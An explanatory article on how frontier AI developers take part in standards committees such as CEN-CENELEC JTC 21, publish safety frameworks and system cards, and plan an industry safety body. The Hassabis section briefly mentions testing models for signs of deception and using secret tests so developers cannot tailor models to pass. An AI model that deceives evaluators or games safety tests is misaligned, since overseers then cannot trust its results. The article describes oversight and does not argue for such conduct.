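# How AI companies take part in standards bodies and publish transparency reports

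## What AI standards and transparency reports are

Artificial intelligence (AI) standards are documents that set out an agreed way to build, test or manage AI systems. In an AI transparency report, a company describes how it does these things itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) contribute to the committees and consortia that write standards. They also publish long reports on the tests they run on their models and the dangers they look for. Companies began most of this work voluntarily, but lawmakers in California and the European Union have since attached legal consequences to parts of it, so a company can now help write a document that a regulator will later use to judge it.

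### What counts as a standard

A standard is a set of rules or guidance for repeated use, agreed on by the people who wrote it. Standards define the dimensions of shipping containers and the format of PDF files, for example. The people who write standards generally can't impose them. Firms follow them because customers and business partners expect it, or because a law refers to them. In AI, people use the word "standard" for formal standards, for specifications that companies agree on among themselves, and for practices so common that everyone expects them.

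A formal standard comes from a recognised organisation that works through committees and votes. A prominent AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. IEC (2023) sells the 51-page document through its web shop. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires an organisation that wants to conform to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and wider impact of its AI systems, keep documents, audit itself and correct what the audit finds. One annex lists reference controls, and a longer one explains how to implement them.

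ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for organisations of any size that make or use AI products. It does not set a threshold that a model must meet. ISO/IEC leave the specific processes open so that each organisation can combine existing frameworks with its own experience. A frontier developer could therefore conform to the standard while choosing for itself how to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

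Companies can also agree on a specification without going through a recognised standards organisation. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021. It publishes a specification for attaching signed information about origin to images, video and audio, so that software from different makers can read it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

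Some practices become standard without any agreed text. The clearest case in frontier AI is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Although no committee had voted on the format, the California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, that the major developers had made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislators said they were making reporting compulsory because some developers' reporting was still too inconsistent or too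 thin.

### Who writes formal AI standards

Subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 handles international AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. It is part of Joint Technical Committee 1 of ISO and IEC, which covers information technology. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, so a company's engineers normally take part through a country's delegation.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, jointly run Europe's own AI committee, JTC 21, which began work in June 2021. According to the European Commission, its job is to write European standards and to adopt international ones where they fit. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site on standards and quality, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and another 35 under development, among them the main ones on risk management and trustworthiness. A third European organisation, ETSI, began in telecommunications and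 has worked mainly on AI in networks and on protecting AI systems from attack.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes standards, and its 7000 series deals with ethical questions in system design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, but it does not regulate AI companies. It contributes research and staff to standards work and publishes its own voluntary guidance, notably the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023.

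### When a voluntary standard acquires legal force

The EU has a set procedure for giving a standard legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a harmonised standard, which supplies the technical detail of an EU law. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, who had asked how it reviews AI standards. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this publication confers a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in another way that it complies with the law.

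One AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has now gone through the whole procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the EU's AI Act. It corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to run a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Between those dates, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk obligations, so providers can already follow an approved standard for requirements that do not yet apply to them.

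The standards that JTC 21 is writing for the Commission affect frontier developers mostly indirectly. They concern high-risk systems, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to member states. If someone builds a general-purpose model into such a system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, the tool's provider has the duty to comply. The AI Act has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, who can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply.

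California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standard that a developer must adopt, but it does require the developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. On a plain reading, if a company commits in its framework to following ISO/IEC 42001, the state can enforce that standard against it.

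### The documents that companies publish

"Transparency report" is a loose term for any document a developer publishes about how it builds, tests or governs its models. The main types differ in subject and in when they are published.

A safety framework is a standing document that sets out a company's rules and applies to successive models. Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth dated version since May 2024. These frameworks use thresholds. OpenAI's has a Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September 2026 the company announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that the model, if suitably equipped, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how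 to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and isolated its internal work on the model more strictly.

A system card is a report on a particular model. It developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. They suggested that a trained model come with a page or two stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. OpenAI called its 2023 report on GPT-4 a "system card", and many people now use the two names interchangeably. The cards vary widely in length. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews" and puts the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports. Anthropic puts nearly everything in the card, which can exceed 200 pages.

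The transparency report required by California's SB 53 is a narrower, legally defined document. A frontier developer must publish it before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers can put the required information in a system card or model card, so a reader may never see a document titled "transparency report."

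Companies choose the form of their own cards and frameworks, subject to legal requirements. An outside index applies the same questions to every developer and scores the answers. The best known is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The first question in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is how the developer acquires its training data. The answer, which earned one point, is largely a quotation from Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 that mentions public web pages, data from third parties and data from users who had opted in. An index entry may therefore contain no new disclosure, but readers can use it to compare companies' answers to the same question.

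### The documents around one release

Anthropic released a model on 1 September 2026 in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The company already had two standing documents in place, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. It had published the framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53's requirement for one, and it also uses it for the EU Code of Practice. In August 2026 it had issued a risk report describing the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic publishes risk reports on their own schedule, and each covers all of its models together.

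In the *System Card* (2026) released with its new model, Anthropic applies the thresholds from its frameworks to the model and says whether the result changes the latest risk report. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The company concluded that the model may cross the threshold and applied the corresponding protections, including automatic conversation filters and security against theft of the model. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of a higher threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

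The card also contains several items that SB 53 requires, such as the restrictions on use, a way to contact the company and a statement that the model produces only text. The model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, also has a system card, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

OpenAI followed a similar order with GPT-6 Astra but published more before and after the launch. Before the release, it described its preparations in *Path to Astra* and promised to publish the test details on launch day. After the launch, according to its change log (OpenAI, 2026), it updated the system card on 22 September with results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations, and a week later it added an appendix on a new product using the model. Anyone who cites a system card should therefore note the version's date.

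### How standards and reports connect

A standard sets what a company must measure and record, which affects what it can report. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must carry out impact assessments and keep documentation, and it can then publish some of that material or show it to an auditor. Reports also influence rules, because committees and legislators need existing texts to work from, and in frontier AI the developers have written most of them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published before SB 53 passed, proposed that the law require a system card at deployment. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment and accepts a system card in its place, so a company already publishing system cards could meet the new duty largely by continuing to do so. The timing does not prove that the proposal led to the clause, since several developers were already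 publishing system cards that legislators could see.

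## How companies take part in formal standards committees

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and companies have no vote. A company takes part by joining one of these national bodies and asking it to send an employee to the European committee. The employee can help write a standard. National bodies then vote on the text, and the European Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act, took almost three and a half years to get through these stages.

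### From the request to a draft

The process began on 22 May 2023, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management and quality management. Companies have no formal role at this stage, because the Commission writes the request and the standards organisations decide whether to accept it. CEN and CENELEC accepted this one, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission amended the request after the AI Act became law. According to the Council of the EU, the new deadline was August 2026.

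Within JTC 21, the quality management standard went to Working Group 2. To get an expert into such a group, a company pays a membership fee to a national body and asks to join its delegation. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained in *Bias baked in* that a company with offices in several countries can do this in each of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published this study of JTC 21 in January 2025.

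The fees do not seem to deter multinationals, and staff time is probably the larger expense. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said that gathering feedback while taking an active part in meetings was a full-time job. Experts usually also pay for their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents, while some other participants had twenty years' experience with the procedure.

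Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country. Drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company's employee can submit text, comment on other people's text, serve as the editor who maintains the draft, or become the convenor, who judges whether the group has reached consensus. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that companies offer their internal policies as input and that those who already have a policy can frame the discussion. If the group adopts much of a company's policy, that company has little to change when the standard takes effect.

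In early 2025 the editor of EN 18286 was a Microsoft employee who had also edited the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission said in February 2026 that Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents smaller firms, held the convenor's post for the same standard.

The group first had to settle whether to write a new standard. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 instead. Other experts objected that it deals with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act deals with products. ISO/IEC 42001 also uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The group agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it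 where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

The European Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the EU AI Act's quality management requirement. Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on its own draft on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### The public enquiry and the vote

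When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body, and the working group then reviews the comments. The enquiry on EN 18286 ran until 22 January 2026. A company can comment in every country where it belongs to the national body, and this again mainly takes staff time. If one of its employees also sits in the working group, they can help decide what to do with the comments.

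National bodies vote on the draft at the enquiry stage, and normally vote again on the finished text in a Formal Vote. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. JTC 21 would then publish the draft and save the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which called the measure exceptional and temporary. Some JTC 21 experts raised concerns. The enquiry is the main chance for people outside the drafting group to change a text, and under the shortcut their comments would come too late to change the first version that companies follow.

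The members seem to have held a second vote on EN 18286 after all. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard, records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026.

Each country takes a single position. A national "mirror committee", which follows the European committee's work, agrees on the position by consensus, and the country's delegates must stick to it. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight and require more than a simple majority. A company's employee can argue for a position in a mirror committee and even lead the national delegation, but has no personal vote. The Commission's officials also have no vote, and neither do the four organisations that EU law recognises as representing small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers.

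Suppose a company has one employee in each of the German, French and Irish mirror committees, and all three persuade their colleagues to reject a draft. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 lists members from 34 countries. If all of them vote, those three votes are 9% of the total by number and somewhat more by weight, so the company still needs many allies to block the text. It has a better chance of influencing the text during drafting. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write. Three employees would be 15% of a group of twenty and 60% of a group of five.

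### The Commission's assessment

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is carried out. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write them. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

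The Commission does the final assessment using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard's requirements must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to repeat the tests. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard in the *Official Journal*, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. It has used outside consultants, including EY, for such reviews, but it relies on its own staff for the AI standards. It confirmed to Corporate Europe Observatory that EY, which has people in JTC 21 and clients in the industry, would not be involved.

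Company employees have no formal part in this stage. The Commission approved EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the standard took effect for the AI Act on 14 October 2026. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

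### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and in their code of conduct they tell participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. But many members mention the committee online. Corporate Europe Observatory looked for members by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom others had clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

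The article lists 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society, while 29 fell outside these groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. The article doesn't mention OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits the committee's focus on high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

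The list was incomplete, as Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200. If the true figure was exactly 200, the list missed 57 people, and the share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of those 57 worked in industry and 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory also could not confirm every person's membership. Its method may have overrepresented consultants, because those who sell advice on the AI Act have a reason to advertise their role, though it saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online.

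The Commission has described JTC 21's membership in two different ways. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people had answered or whether "independents" included consultants, and the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access.

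Figures for the national committees are more reliable because a few national bodies publish their membership lists. Industry held more than half the seats in the French, British and Dutch AI committees when Corporate Europe Observatory examined them. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

Even an exact count of seats would be a poor measure of influence. Many members hardly take part, while an editor or convenor can affect every page. A consultant may be working for an undisclosed client, and a company can speak through several delegations at once. Companies also disagree among themselves, so it would be wrong to treat the 55% as a single bloc. More than half of the corporate members on the list represented European firms, in fields from telecoms to medical devices, and most of these firms had only one person there.

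### Evidence of influence on the text

One long-time participant in the meetings told Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of corporate lobbying, that people from seven countries had raised their hands at the same time and voiced very similar opinions, although "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who sat in another country's delegation. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. These accounts come from a few people the group chose to interview, several of them anonymous, so they can't show how common the practice is.

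Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Institut Polytechnique de Paris, 2025), drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could pay for it. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work.

Gornet also gives a reason why standards could be weak even without company influence. The AI Act expects technical specialists to turn fundamental rights into requirements. Many of them find this confusing, and they are under pressure to finish on time. Standards bodies avoid the hard value judgements by keeping the text general.

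Nobody appears to have published a study tracing a company's proposal from submission to the final wording of a JTC 21 standard. The confidentiality of drafts and minutes would make such a study difficult. Corporate Europe Observatory examined who edits the international standards on which JTC 21 draws. A progress chart published by the committee named editors for seven of them, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. However, this evidence doesn't show what the editors changed.

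The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to a test of large companies' influence. If the expert's account is right, they wanted Europe to adopt that text, and they did not get it. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 contains explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which helps companies that already follow the international standard build on that work. Another annex, on consulting people about effects on their fundamental rights, is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

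### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name the clients they represent, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint (2025/1974/MIK) concerned the Commission's supervision of them.

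Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice supported the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. It also said the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check the standard before publication. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people must have free access to the law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if these standards are law, the process of writing them should also be open and accountable.

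The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman), she cited its earlier statement to the campaign group that it was not responsible for the content that the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

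In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely and said it was doing so. It said it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for, since the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each of them. It also read *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly. A standard has legal effects only once it is cited in the *Official Journal*, so the Commission did not consider drafts, minutes and agendas part of EU law. It concluded that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC and that it therefore had to refuse access.

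Corporate Europe Observatory had also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, because publishing an expert's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

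Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she pointed out that the Court had ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* only on finished and approved standards. It had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes or lists of participants.

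Ombudsman Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

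### Whether public review is enough

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. The Commission replies that technical standards need people who know the technology, many of whom work for companies, and that public officials check the standards before they have any legal effect.

The need for expertise is a good reason to include companies in standards committees. It is a weaker reason to let a company send several people through different countries, and it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret. Some of the questions also aren't technical. The AI Act requires providers to reduce certain risks to an "acceptable" level. An engineer can measure how often a recruitment tool rejects equally qualified men and women, but deciding how large a difference is acceptable requires a value judgement.

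In its official check, the Commission did reject ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, and its 2025 review found faults that the committee still had time to correct. The check works best when a text plainly conflicts with the law. Where the law is vague, a strict and a lenient standard may both be consistent with it, and officials who can only accept or refuse will find it hard to turn down the lenient one. A refusal would also leave companies without an approved standard, perhaps shortly before a legal deadline. The Ombudsman's finding doesn't remove this difficulty, because her inquiry covered how the Commission supervises the process, not how strict the standards should be.

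There is good evidence that large companies have an advantage in drafting, and some evidence that the Commission can stop an unsuitable text. It is still unknown whether company influence weakened EN 18286.

EU funding partly evens out the resources. The Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS mostly follows the AI work from a distance.

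Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw of Beyond Reach Consulting propose a "twin track" for drafting standards, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would still write standards that make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. Where the interests of providers and other people conflict, or the subject is politically contested, the Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications", technical requirements that Article 41 of the AI Act already allows it to adopt itself. Yeung and Shaw regard JTC 21's standards for high-risk AI as a good example of work that needs this more open process.

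Under Yeung and Shaw's plan, a public institution would be responsible for the value judgements. Companies' knowledge and money would still matter, because the Commission would need technical advice and companies would try to influence it. Yeung and Shaw do not specify exactly how to decide which track a standard belongs on. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes a firmer boundary, with a law that would bar using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

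In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

### Where the AI Act standards stand

EN 18286 covers only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the other standards were far behind it in November 2025, according to ETUC. The cybersecurity draft was nearly ready for public enquiry. The group on risk management was still settling disagreements over its text, and the standards on bias and dataset quality had not yet reached a working draft. The Luxembourg government still lists the main standards on risk management and trustworthiness as under development, although the August 2026 deadline has passed.

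In October 2025, the technical board asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups to speed up the six most delayed drafts. It wanted experts who were already active in the committee. Choosing them saves time but favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

The delay has also changed the law. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the dates were moved partly so that standards and guidance would be available before the requirements apply. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down to keep the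 work at the international level. They offered no proof, and the overstretched experts and difficult subject matter that Gornet describes could explain much of the delay.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of its public enquiry to citation. A standard that takes as long would have to enter its enquiry around now, in December 2026, to be in place when the first high-risk requirements apply.

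## Standards bodies founded by the AI companies

Companies have no vote in JTC 21. If they set up their own standards body, they can choose the members, vote directly and publish a text as soon as they agree on it. Such a text has less legal weight, because following it doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with EU law.

### How these bodies work

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund it, and only companies that develop frontier models can join. This excludes consumer groups and trade unions, which can send experts to JTC 21.

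The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as writing a safety framework and testing models for biological risks. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They exchange this information privately, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they share. The Forum also has no power to fine a member that ignores its guidance.

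Companies agree more easily on technical specifications, because they all gain when their products work together. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI applications use outside tools such as calendars and databases. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take 200 separate pieces of software without a common format, but takes only 30 with one, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once. OpenAI and Google had both announced support for MCP by April 2025, five months after its release, while EN 18286 took almost three and a half years.

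Working this quickly left a gap in the first version of MCP, which had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a remote tool. The developers added one four months later. A formal committee might have caught the gap in a public enquiry, but nobody would have had a protocol to use in the meantime.

Anthropic controlled MCP alone at first. In December 2025 it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Companies pay to be members. The governing board controls the budget and admits new projects, while a small group of "core maintainers" votes on changes to the protocol, which anyone can propose in public. Under the rules at the time of the transfer, maintainers served as individuals and no company had a reserved seat.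 However, two lead maintainers, who had both created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto any decision.

MCP needs little enforcement, because a product that departs from the protocol stops working with other products. A safety standard has no such built-in penalty, since a model works just as well for customers if its developer skips a test it promised to run. A safety body therefore needs another way to make its members comply.

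### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

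The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". This would apply to models from any country, including open models, which other people can download. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. It would design the first tests with the developers, but later create its own secret tests so that developers couldn't tailor their models to them. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a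 slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

Read literally, "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model a week before launch and still take part. Because the review is tied to release, it would also leave out a model that a company uses only internally.

Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent of the industry and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers had reason to want a fixed procedure, because in June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted binding rules, but preferred a government agency like the Federal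 Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

### From a federal plan to an industry plan

The White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal within three days, according to a Bloomberg report. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

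On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the work had been going on for several weeks.

Most of the details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name, SAFA, comes from the same report. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive.

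*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of that report by 李, describes SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it had too few resources to keep up.

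According to the same account, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If so, SAFA could be a first step towards a supervised body, or it could give the government a reason not to get more involved.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached its thresholds, but nobody has settled how membership would work. Companies left out would avoid the cost of the tests but might have no say in the rules, which would matter if large customers began to ask for SAFA's approval. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to how few companies would write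 them.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, according to 李. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already covers safety practice and includes all three of SAFA's planners. SAFA would add something substantial if it could check its members' conduct and penalise them for breaking rules.

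### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that an industry funds and runs it to set and enforce rules for its members. But it works within federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates US financial markets, supervises it closely.

| Function | FINRA | SAFA, as planned or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join | No law requires a developer to join, and the terms are undecided |
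| Writing rules | The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them | SAFA would set its own standards without government oversight |
| Checking members | Examines firms and runs qualification exams for individual brokers | Would support outside tests before release and might run some itself |
| Incident reports | Firms must report specified events, many of them within 30 days | Would write reporting rules; no deadlines are known |
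| Auditors | Does not accredit firms' auditors, who register with a separate board that the SEC oversees | Would accredit auditors itself |
| Penalties | Can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a court | Not set out |
| Funding | Mainly fees from members | Not reported; Hassabis wanted mostly industry money |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not reported; Hassabis wanted an independent majority |

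The largest difference between FINRA and SAFA is supervision. If a small brokerage thinks a proposed FINRA rule favours big banks, it can complain to the SEC, which can refuse to approve the rule. A small AI developer with the same complaint about SAFA would have to persuade SAFA itself or go to court.

Supervision also affects how much power a private body can lawfully have. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm was likely to show that a private organisation cannot have that much power without government control. If Congress required every frontier model to pass SAFA's tests, it would therefore probably have to put an agency in charge of SAFA.

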